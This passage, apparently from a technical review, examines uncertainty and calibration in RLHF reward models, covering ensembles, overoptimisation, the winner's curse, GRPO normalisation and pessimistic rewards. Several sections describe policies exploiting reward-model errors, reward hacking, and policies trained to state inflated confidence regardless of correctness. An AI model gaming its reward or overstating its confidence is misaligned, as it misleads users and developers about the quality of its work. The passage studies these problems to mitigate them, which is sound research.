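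With Gemma 2B as the base model and 40,000 comparisons, the method reached 72.5% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for a standard Bradley–Terry model and 65.2% for an ensemble of them. On the hardest pairs in RM-Bench, where the worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. When a strong eight-billion-parameter reward model was trained further with this method, its RewardBench accuracy rose only from 93.1% to 93.6%.

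These results support the method as a way to resist misleading features, but the main experiments measure accuracy and bias, not whether its uncertainty is calibrated. InfoRM, a competing method that restricts how much information the features carry, reached 71.2% in the same setting, so much of the gain may come from simpler features. Duan and colleagues recommend weighting the KL penalty by only 0.00001. At that weight, the prior has little influence on the factor strengths of an individual answer, and the spread of those strengths may reflect the training settings more than ambiguous preferences.

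### The RewardUQ comparison

Most papers on reward uncertainty adopt one method and report how well it works in some application. *RewardUQ* compares four under the same conditions:

| Method | Source of variation | Trained parts | Largest starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small two-layer networks | Heads only | 32 billion parameters |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 adapters of rank 16, each with a linear head | Adapters and heads | 4 billion |
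| Dropout | 20 masks | A policy, by DPO | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Distribution over the final weights | Final layer only | 32 billion |

Dropout appears among the expensive methods because this version fine-tunes a whole language model, even though the masks themselves cost little.

Each method started from two families of models. The Qwen3 models are general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers chose the settings on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training comparisons, and then also trained each method on a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 comparisons and a Tulu 3 dataset of about 273,000. They tested all the models on RewardBench and compared them mainly by the ranking score described earlier,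 which rewards confident correct rankings and penalises confident wrong ones.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Starting from Skywork gave higher accuracy and more confident correct rankings than starting from a general Qwen3 model. The two methods that keep the language model frozen benefited most, since they depend entirely on its features. When started from Qwen3, both did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout, which can adjust the features. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work, which started from general models, could have done better with a starting model already tuned for rewards.

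That advice is useful, but it concerns accuracy as much as uncertainty. A Skywork model has already been trained on 26 million comparisons, and better rankings raise the score even if the uncertainty estimates are no more informative. The H matrix of a Bayesian head is built from only the new comparisons, so it doesn't account for errors in the Skywork features left by the earlier training.

Calibration differed little between methods. In the detailed analysis of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, ECE stayed below 0.1 for all four methods, and the error in the probability bounds stayed below 0.01. These values are low partly because the researchers applied upper limits when choosing settings. Across all models, the appendix reports that ECE was typically below 0.10 and bound error below 0.04. It notes one exception, the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose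 bound error rose sharply, possibly because of overfitting.

The evidence on how overconfidence varies with model size is mixed. The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, and *RewardUQ* attributes this to greater overconfidence in larger models. Yet its calibration plots show that the smaller models, whose probabilities mostly lie near 50%, were slightly overconfident when they were certain. According to the appendix, larger models were confident and wrong on a smaller share of pairs and confident and right on a larger share, but the first share changed more slowly with size than the second.

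These findings can all be true together. Suppose a small model ranks 20% of all pairs wrongly and is confident on 4% of all pairs that it gets wrong, while for a large model the figures are 10% and 3%. The large model makes fewer confident errors, but they make up 30% of its errors, compared with 20% for the small model. A developer who uses the model's doubt to catch errors would therefore catch a smaller fraction of the large model's errors. The comparison does not establish that the large model's probabilities are less well calibrated.

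In *RewardUQ*, the researchers deliberately trained no policy on any of these rewards so that they could judge the uncertainty estimates separately from the complications of reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore gives no direct evidence about which method would produce the best policy.

### When the members are wrong together

The main weakness of an ensemble is that its members can agree on a wrong score. Write member k's reward as

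r_k = true reward + b + e_k

where b is an error that all the members share and e_k is that member's own. The standard deviation between members reflects only the e_k. Suppose b is 2 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The ensemble reports a doubt of about 0.3 for a score that is wrong by about 2. Averaging five members with independent errors reduces the individual part to 0.13 but leaves the shared part at 2. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the corresponding result for policies: a larger ensemble removes independent errors, but the policy converges to the one that the shared bias favours.

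Ensemble members that start from the same language model can share errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of language models. The researchers traced these differences to the pretrained models and still found them after controlling the source and amount of preference data. Ten reward heads on one Gemma model would all inherit its leanings, so comparing the heads with one another could not reveal those leanings.

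Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much the pretraining run affects a reward model. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on summaries and dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. A model's top-ranked answer also scored higher with models from the same run than with models from other runs. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore misses some of the uncertainty.

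This may explain the early results of Gleave and Irving, whose ensembles all started from a single pretrained model. To measure the true error, they trained an "oracle" on all their human comparisons and sampled new labels from its predictions, so they knew the exact probability behind each label. They then trained ensembles on part of this data. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, and using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label was no better than choosing at random. They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar.

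Pretraining several language models is expensive and only a partial remedy. Eisenstein and colleagues found errors shared by ensemble members from all five pretraining runs. They suggest that all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, and that dropout and epistemic neural networks may fail in the same way. Mixing models from different developers should add variety, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between pairs of language models even when both were wrong. Models with the same architecture agreed more on errors, as did more accurate models, so choosing the best available members can make their errors more alike.

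A Bayesian head has a related limitation. Its estimated uncertainty grows as an answer's features move away from the training data, but it doesn't account for errors in the features themselves. If the frozen language model gives the safe and unsafe Swahili answers the same features, their difference is zero, so the head predicts a margin of zero with no uncertainty.

High disagreement within an ensemble is a reason to distrust its score. The members can also share an error, so their agreement is not evidence that the score is right. A developer can find shared errors only by checking the scores against something outside the ensemble, such as new labels from people who know the subject. If every member gives a set of Swahili answers a 95% chance of being preferred, but Swahili-speaking raters choose them only 70% of the time, the members share an error that the standard deviation of their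 predictions could not show.

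## Why does miscalibration matter when a policy is trained on the reward?

The harm a reward error does depends on how a developer uses the reward. In KL-penalised training, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so the size of the rewards matters as well as their order.

Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write A or B in the earlier example, where 70% of raters prefer A, and β is 0.5. Dividing the correct margin of 0.85 by 0.5 doubles it, which squares the raters' odds of 7 to 3. The odds become 49 to 9, so the trained policy writes A 84% of the time. If the reward model triples every margin, the odds become about 161 to 1 and the policy writes A 99% of the time. Both reward models rank A first, but training on the second almost eliminates an answer that 30% of raters prefer.

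With β = 1 the policy would reproduce the raters' 70% split, and a smaller β favours the majority more strongly, so 84% is not inherently the right figure. But a developer can only choose this balance deliberately if the reward margins accurately reflect how the raters split.

### Inflation that β cannot absorb

The optimal policy depends on the rewards only through r/β, so raising β from 0.5 to 1.5 exactly cancels the tripling and brings A back to 84%. A developer who tunes β through trial runs would make this correction without measuring calibration, so uniform inflation does little harm.

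Without a KL penalty, the overall scale of the rewards matters even less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the penalty to zero in most of their experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They expected rescaling the rewards to make almost no difference, because their optimiser, Adam, adjusts for the overall size of the gradients.

The damage comes from inflation that differs between prompts or between kinds of answer. Suppose a reward model's margins are correct for code and three times too large for poems, and 70% of raters prefer A in both subjects:

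| β | Share of A on code | Share of A on poems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 64% | 84% |

No single β gives 84% in both columns. At β = 0.5, the policy also moves much further from its starting point on poems (a KL divergence of 0.66) than on code (0.26). The policy changes most where the reward model's scores are most exaggerated, and ranking accuracy does not measure that exaggeration.

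A reward model that inflates some answers to a prompt more than others can also change their order. Suppose a plain answer is worth 0, a careful one 1.0 and a confident-sounding one 0.6. With correct rewards and β = 0.5, a policy that starts with equal probabilities ends up writing the careful answer 63% of the time and the confident one 28%. If the reward model triples the value of sounding confident, the confident answer scores 1.8, and the policy ends up writing it 81% of the time and the careful one 16%.

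### Selection of errors

Optimising a policy against a reward model favours answers that the model scores too high, even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose a reward model scores 16 equally good answers, with independent normal errors that have mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest score will be about 1.8 too high on average. With four answers it will be about 1.0 too high, and with 64 about 2.3.

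Economists call this the winner's curse. Even if most bidders in an auction guess an item's value sensibly, the highest bid tends to come from someone who guessed too high. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a review of bias and noise in decisions, mentions classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

If the answers also differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement as

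(1 − h²) · σ · κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real quality, and κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, about 1.77 for n = 16. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, then σ is 1.41 and h² is 0.5. The winner scores 2.5 above the average answer but is really only 1.25 better. Selection helps, but by half as much as the scores imply. Halving every score's distance from the average would correct the forecast, yet the same answer would win.

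When the reward model is less reliable on some answers than on others, choosing the highest-scoring answer favors the ones it scores less reliably. Suppose the 16 answers are again equally good, but the errors have a standard deviation of 2 on four of them and 1 on the other twelve. One of those four gets the highest score about 60% of the time, although they make up a quarter of the set.

This becomes harmful if the unreliable scores belong to worse answers. Suppose eight good answers are worth 1 and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while eight bad answers are worth 0 and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The reward model ranks a random good answer above a random bad one 69% of the time. But the highest of the 16 scores belongs to a bad answer about 82% of the time, so picking the highest-scoring answer is worse than choosing at random.

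Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Whether or Where?*. They study best-of-n sampling, in which a developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed and vary most among low-quality answers, best-of-n can do worse than picking an answer at random. This kind of failure occurred in one of their simulations with a reward model whose ranking accuracy was 83%.

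In best-of-n sampling, increasing n can lower the average true quality of the chosen answer only if, somewhere in the reward model's ranking, higher-ranked answers are worse on average than lower-ranked ones. Calibration matters most at the top of the ranking, because at n = 64 half of the chosen answers come from roughly the top 1% of scores. An error confined to that 1% would barely change an ECE or an accuracy calculated over all answers.

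### Overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues were the first to systematically measure what happens as a policy is optimised further against a reward model. Labels from human raters would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these. They then optimised policies against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

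The small model's reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d · (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

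The gold model gave only hard labels, so Gao and colleagues later rescaled the small models' rewards using soft labels. This recalibration did not change the best-of-n results, so correcting the overall scale would not have prevented the decline.

Selecting for random errors explains only part of that decline. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, answers with higher scores are better on average, so the gold reward should grow more slowly than the learned reward but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

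Rare but very large errors are another possible cause. Gui and colleagues analyse errors that are independent of quality. If the errors are normally distributed, the chosen answer keeps improving as n grows. If they follow a Laplace distribution, where large errors are more common, its quality levels off. With still heavier tails, an extreme score gives almost no information about quality, so the benefit of selection eventually disappears.

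In practice, best-of-n seems fairly robust at moderate n. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of learned reward models and tasks with verifiable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate mathematics test, one reward model scored answers without being given the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was about six points lower at n = 256. When the same model was also given the questions, accuracy showed no clear decline.

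Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given amount of preference data can safely take a policy. In their model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min(K, log M) )

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds about log M, further movement cannot bring a larger gain and risks overoptimisation. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Over that range √(log M) grows by only 40%, and the best gold reward grew at a similarly slow pace. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The rule held both for best-of-n and for policies weighted by exp(r/β).

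A reward model that is well calibrated before training can still be overoptimised, because training changes the answers it scores. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate and calibrated on its historical data. The decision it rates highest lies where those data are sparse, and its real benefit is zero.

Agnihotri and Kapoor observed a milder version while training a small language model on mathematics problems. They had calibrated the judge that supplied the reward on problems of mixed difficulty. On the full problem set, the average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy. When they trained only on problems the policy usually failed, the judge rated the policy's answers 28% likely to be correct on average, but only 17% were.

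### What each algorithm uses

Whether a wrong scale affects the policy depends on the algorithm. The table shows what happens if a reward model triples all its rewards, or only its rewards for poems.

| Method | What it uses | All rewards tripled | Only poem rewards tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Order of answers within a prompt | No effect | No effect |
| KL-penalised training with fixed β | Reward differences within a prompt, divided by β | Policy moves too far, unless β also triples | Policy moves too far on poems |
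| GRPO with division by the standard deviation | Differences within a group, relative to the group's spread | No effect | No effect |
| GRPO without that division | Differences within a group | Larger updates relative to the KL penalty | Larger updates on poems |
| Thresholds and mixtures of rewards | The values themselves | Different answers pass or win | Different poems pass or win |

Best-of-n is the simplest case because recalibrating the rewards doesn't change which answer is selected, as long as the answers stay in the same order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy is always optimal for best-of-n.

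Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. In its original form, the training signal for answer i is

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive training signal makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the rewards in one group are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and in another 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03. After normalization within each group, the signals are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 in both. The reward model predicts that 99.8% of raters prefer the best answer to the worst in the first group, but only 51.5% in the second, yet the policy gets an equally strong training signal from each.

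Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within a group therefore protects against inflated margins, even when the inflation differs between prompts, but it also discards correct information that answers are nearly tied. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as true quality plus noise. When the answers in a group are almost equally good, most of the spread is noise, and the division magnifies it. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the resulting error in the policy's updates. This limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

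In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality*, removing the division when training with a Bradley–Terry reward model raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%. The policy's answers also became slightly more varied. The division made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics.

The harm does not always occur. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained recommendation models on fractional rewards based on people's choices. Division can give an item named by one person out of 40 the same signal as an item named by all 40. One training run that used division diverged, but division improved the results in another setting, and the paper describes the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

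Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation can also damage the calibration of a policy that makes forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a language model to predict events, with the Brier score or the log score as its reward. These scores favour honest probabilities, but the division distorts that incentive. The model's probabilities became too extreme, while its accuracy stayed about the same. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average without dividing (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026), so the size of the rewards still affects the update.

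Thresholds need a correct scale because they compare a reward with a fixed value. Suppose a developer keeps an answer for further training only if its reward implies at least a 90% chance of beating a reference answer. If 70% of raters prefer an answer to the reference, the correct reward margin is 0.85, and the answer is rejected. If the reward model triples that margin, the implied chance rises to 93%, and the answer is kept.

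Mixtures of rewards have a similar problem. Suppose a helpfulness model favours answer A by 0.85, a safety model favours answer B by 1.5, and the developer adds the two rewards. B scores higher by 0.65. If the helpfulness model triples its margins, A scores higher by 1.05, as if the developer had given helpfulness three times the weight.

Even if every preference probability is calibrated, rewards may not be comparable across prompts, because each prompt's rewards include an arbitrary constant. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring tenth of all answers in a dataset, the selection could favour some prompts over others. Scoring each answer against a reference answer to the same prompt cancels the constant, but the result then depends on how good the reference is.

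### Accuracy, calibration and training outcomes

A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts reinforcement learning results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *R-Align* (2026) trained the same starting policy with two reward models that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. One policy kept improving, while the other collapsed even though its reward kept rising. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not reliably produce better policies. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

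Razin and colleagues identify one reason for the mismatch. A reward model may rank every answer correctly but give nearly the same reward to all the answers the policy is likely to write, which leaves the policy little to learn from. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the reward over the policy's own answers. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

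To test this, they used the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth and trained five other reward models on its labels, using answers from the policy, the UltraFeedback dataset or a mixture of the two. They also compressed the ground truth's rewards to create a model with perfect accuracy and low variance. All the rewards were on a common scale, so differences in scale do not explain the differences in variance in the table.

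| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed ground truth improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first two passes through the prompts, one learned reward model improved the policy more than the ground truth itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with the average of the two. These correlations come from only a few rewards, including a perfectly accurate one that Razin and colleagues designed to be slow, so the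 negative correlation for accuracy is not typical.

High reward variance speeds up training whether or not the reward is right. In longer runs with learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward while moving less from the starting policy. Low variance can be correct, because a calibrated model should give similar rewards to answers on which raters are evenly split. Razin and colleagues therefore show that small reward differences can slow training, but not that larger differences are better calibrated.

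The effect of an error also depends on which answers the policy already writes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified policy in which each answer's score grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the policy's average reward). Suppose the policy writes a mediocre answer worth 0.5 with probability 60%, an excellent one worth 1 with probability 1%, and answers worth 0 the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.31. The mediocre answer's score grows more than sixteen times as fast as the excellent one's, and the policy can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time.

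Giving a mediocre answer too low a reward is an error, but it could speed up learning. An error on an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect. Shang and colleagues built versions of ranking accuracy that weight errors by their expected harm. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Few experiments test whether better calibration leads to a better policy, and Agnihotri and Kapoor come closest. They trained the same small language model with their calibrated judge and with the next-word judge from their benchmark comparison, using GRPO without division. On the policy's own answers during training, the ECE was 0.074 for the calibrated judge and 0.141 for the next-word judge. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the calibrated judge and to 75.5% with the next-word judge.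 The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points, so the advantage may be due to chance.

The difference was small partly because all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong in 57% of the groups, and the policy could learn little from either judge's scores on those groups. The calibrated judge also ranked answers better, so even a clear advantage would not have shown that calibration was the cause.

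### Reward models that favour confident answers

Reward inflation can differ between kinds of answer. For example, some reward models overvalue a confident tone. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) added a line to each answer in pairs from RewardBench, stating a confidence from 0 to 10. High confidence scores were chosen at random between 7 and 10, and low ones between 0 and 3. The table shows how often ArmoRM preferred each version.

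| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer or worse answer, no confidence stated | 2,737 | 231 |
| Better answer with high or low confidence | 2,884 | 89 |
| Worse answer with high or low confidence | 2,598 | 374 |
| Better answer with low confidence or worse answer with high confidence | 1,198 | 1,754 |

In the third row, both versions contain the same rejected answer and differ only in stated confidence, yet ArmoRM preferred the confident one 87% of the time. This is stronger evidence of bias than a preference for high confidence on the better answers, which could be reasonable. In the last row, the stated confidence reversed many of ArmoRM's rankings. A second model, trained by DPO, had a weaker bias and preferred the confident version of a worse answer 59% of the time. Real answers rarely end with a confidence score, so the effect may be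 larger or smaller for an ordinary confident tone.

Leng and colleagues tested language models on multiple-choice questions before and after PPO or DPO training with such rewards. Before training, the models stated a wide range of confidence levels, but afterwards, as expected, they mostly stated high ones, whether or not their answers were correct.

To test whether the reward was responsible, Leng and colleagues trained the reward model further on answers with stated confidence, using a loss that favours high confidence on the better answer of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. With Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PPO with the corrected reward model lowered ECE by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary PPO. The ECE here measures the policy's confidence in its own answers, so the reward model's error in valuing confidence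 had affected the confidence that the policy reports to users.

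## Does using uncertainty in policy training help?

The usual way to use uncertainty estimates in policy training is pessimism, which lowers an answer's reward when the reward model is uncertain about it. Optimisation favours answers that the reward model scores too high, so this penalty might steer the policy away from many of them.

### The pessimistic reward

Hahami and colleagues derive such a penalty from an imaginary game. The reward model supplies a distribution p over an answer's reward, for example the scores of an ensemble's members with equal weights. An opponent may replace p with any other distribution q. The opponent wants the average reward to be low, but pays β times the KL divergence of q from p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

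r̃ = min over q of [ E_q(r) + β · KL(q ‖ p) ]

The opponent's best q is proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β), which moves probability towards low rewards. Write Z for the average of exp(−r/β) under p. Then log(q/p) = −r/β − log Z, so the opponent pays −E_q(r) − β log Z. Adding the average reward E_q(r) cancels the first term and leaves

r̃ = −β log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

Suppose eight of ten ensemble members score an answer +2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2. At β = 1, Z is 0.8 × 0.135 + 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.586, so the pessimistic reward is −0.46. The opponent reaches this value by raising the combined weight of the two low scores from 20% to 93%, which lowers the average reward to −1.73 and incurs a penalty of 1.27.

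Three simpler rules follow from this formula. When β is very large, any departure from p costs too much, and the pessimistic reward equals the mean. As β approaches zero, departures cost nothing, and the reward falls to the lowest member's score. In between, Hahami and colleagues expand the formula in powers of 1/β:

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here μ is the mean, σ² the variance and κ₃ the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when a few scores lie far below the rest. If p is a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero, so the mean minus σ²/(2β) is exact. For the ten scores in the example it is only an approximation:

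| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean minus σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At β = 0.25 the approximation is lower than every member's score. At β = 1 it is too high, because it ignores how far the two dissenting scores lie below the others. The table's variance of 2.56 comes from dividing by K. Dividing by K − 1, as Hahami and colleagues do for samples, lowers the last two approximations to −0.22 and −4.49. They still recommend the approximation as a default, because ensembles of three to ten members are too small to estimate the later terms. A developer could at least stop the penalised reward from falling below the lowest member's score.

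In this scheme, β sets how heavily the scheme penalizes both changes to the policy and the opponent's changes to p. Hahami and colleagues use one value for both to keep things simple, but say the two need not be equal. With a single value, the variance penalty in the reward is divided by β, and the optimal policy divides the reward by β again. The variance therefore enters the policy's exponent as σ²/(2β²), so halving β quadruples the penalty there.

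Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a penalty. Hahami and colleagues also treat policy training as a form of Bayesian inference, which gives the same formula with the signs reversed, β log E[exp(r/β)]. In the example at β = 1 it equals 1.78, so uncertainty raises the reward above the mean. A developer who trusts p and wants the best average result should use the mean reward instead of either formula. The training objective weights each reward by the policy's probability of writing that answer, so averaging the objective over p replaces each reward with its mean.

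Penalising uncertainty makes sense for a developer who cares more about avoiding bad answers than about average quality, or who suspects that mean scores are too high where uncertainty is high. Overoptimisation is a good reason to suspect this, but experiments are needed to show whether the penalty helps, and Hahami and colleagues report no training runs.

The uncertainty penalty affects only the choice between answers to the same prompt, so it gives no protection on a prompt that is unfamiliar as a whole. For example, if the reward model is equally uncertain about every answer to a Swahili question, the penalty subtracts the same amount from each, and the optimal policy doesn't change.

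### Training runs with penalised rewards

All three rules predate this derivation. Coste and colleagues introduced them for reward-model ensembles in a 2024 paper, using a freely chosen multiple of the variance, and found that the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for best-of-n and PPO, but also found errors that all the members shared, which no rule for combining their scores can remove. According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein's team also found that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

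Another drawback of using the minimum is that it tends to fall further below the mean as the ensemble grows. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of twenty is 1.9 below.

Sun and colleagues compared these rules with their distributional reward model, PURM. They used PPO to train a policy, Qwen2.5-3B, on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4o-mini then judged the policy's answers to test prompts against GPT-4o's answers. Before PPO, the policy won 14.6% of these comparisons. The table shows each policy's best win rate and the training step at which it occurred.

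| Reward | Step of best result | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five models, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five models, minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
| Five models, mean minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Several heads on one model, using the lowest | 832 | 40.7% |
| PURM with penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

All the ensembles delayed the decline, but only the minimum beat the single score. Its 1.2-point gain was small for the extra compute needed to run five times as many reward models. PURM did better by 5.6 points with one reward model. Sun and colleagues give no error bars, and each figure is the highest point on a training curve, so small differences may be noise.

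The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also be unreliable. A three-billion-parameter policy beat GPT-4o in more than half of the comparisons, which suggests that the judge may be biased toward some of the surface features that the policy learned to produce.

PURM's gain seems to come from the penalty. With the penalty's weight λ set to zero, training went about as well as with a single score. It went best with λ = 10, and with λ = 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. But it isn't clear that the penalty penalizes uncertainty, because it is λ times the average overlap described earlier, which is small for any answer whose mean reward is far from those of other recent answers.

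For example, suppose all the distributions have a standard deviation of 1 and the recent answers have a mean of 0. A new answer with a mean of 0 has an overlap of 1, and one with a mean of 2 has an overlap of 0.61. With λ = 10, the penalties are 10 and 6.1, so the second answer's lead grows from 2 to 5.9. Increasing the lead of an unusually high score is close to the opposite of pessimism. Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation, and the policy did worse. Their result is therefore better evidence for this particular reward than for pessimism in general.

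During PPO, Lou and colleagues penalised any answer whose uncertainty, as estimated by their uncertainty-aware reward model (URM), exceeded a fixed limit. GPT-4 compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, once in each order. Without the penalty, the trained policy won 60.2% of comparisons. It won more often with limits of 10, 30 and 50, and most often with 50, the loosest. They think the stricter limits left too few usable rewards to learn from.

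The effect was larger with iterative DPO. In each round, the policy wrote several answers to each of 8,000 prompts, URM ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the resulting pairs. Training on every pair made the policy much worse. Training on the half with the lowest uncertainty made it better than a policy trained with a reward model designed for that starting policy. This suggests that the high-uncertainty pairs were harmful, though a comparison with a random half would have been more convincing.

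### Penalising disagreement between people

URM's variance describes how much an answer's ratings vary, so a limit on it excludes answers people disagree about as well as answers the reward model can't judge. Dorka penalises disagreement on purpose, to avoid answers that some users would find very bad. Each answer's reward is the average of −exp(−λr) over the distribution the quantile model predicts.

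Dorka's measure is closely related to the pessimistic reward. With λ = 1/β, both formulas depend on the same average, so they rank answers identically, but they space them differently. When the reward is certain and λ = 1, raising it from −2 to 0 improves Dorka's measure by 6.4, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.12. So even without uncertainty, a policy trained on this measure gains little by turning a good answer into an excellent one.

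Dorka trained two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on the same Anthropic prompts, one with this measure and one with the mean reward. The policy trained with the measure scored higher at the lowest quantiles, from 5% to 25%, and had a similar mean. The same quantile model supplied the rewards and scored the answers, so the experiment shows that the policy learned to score well on the measure, but not that people would find fewer of its answers very bad.

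Penalising disagreement can also nearly eliminate an answer that many people like. For example, the blunt and the sympathetic reply to someone panicking about a presentation might have the same mean reward, but variances of 4 and 1 because raters disagree more about bluntness. With β = 0.5 and the penalty σ²/(2β), the sympathetic reply's penalised reward is 3 higher. A policy that started out equally likely to write either reply would end up writing the blunt one about once in 400 times.

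Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, nevertheless discounts rewards for both kinds of uncertainty, giving a reward less weight when the value estimates in an ensemble disagree or when annotators do. In grid worlds, this reduced reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6%. In tests on simulated walking and hopping robots, Singha also found almost no safety violations, even with annotation noise of up to 30%.

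These are small control problems with simulated annotators, where the true reward is known and the traps are built in. Singha assumes that the size of the reward's error is bounded by a quantity that grows with the uncertainty. That assumption can fail for language models, because ensemble members often agree on a wrong score. High disagreement between raters also doesn't necessarily mean that the average reward is wrong.

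### The cost to exploration

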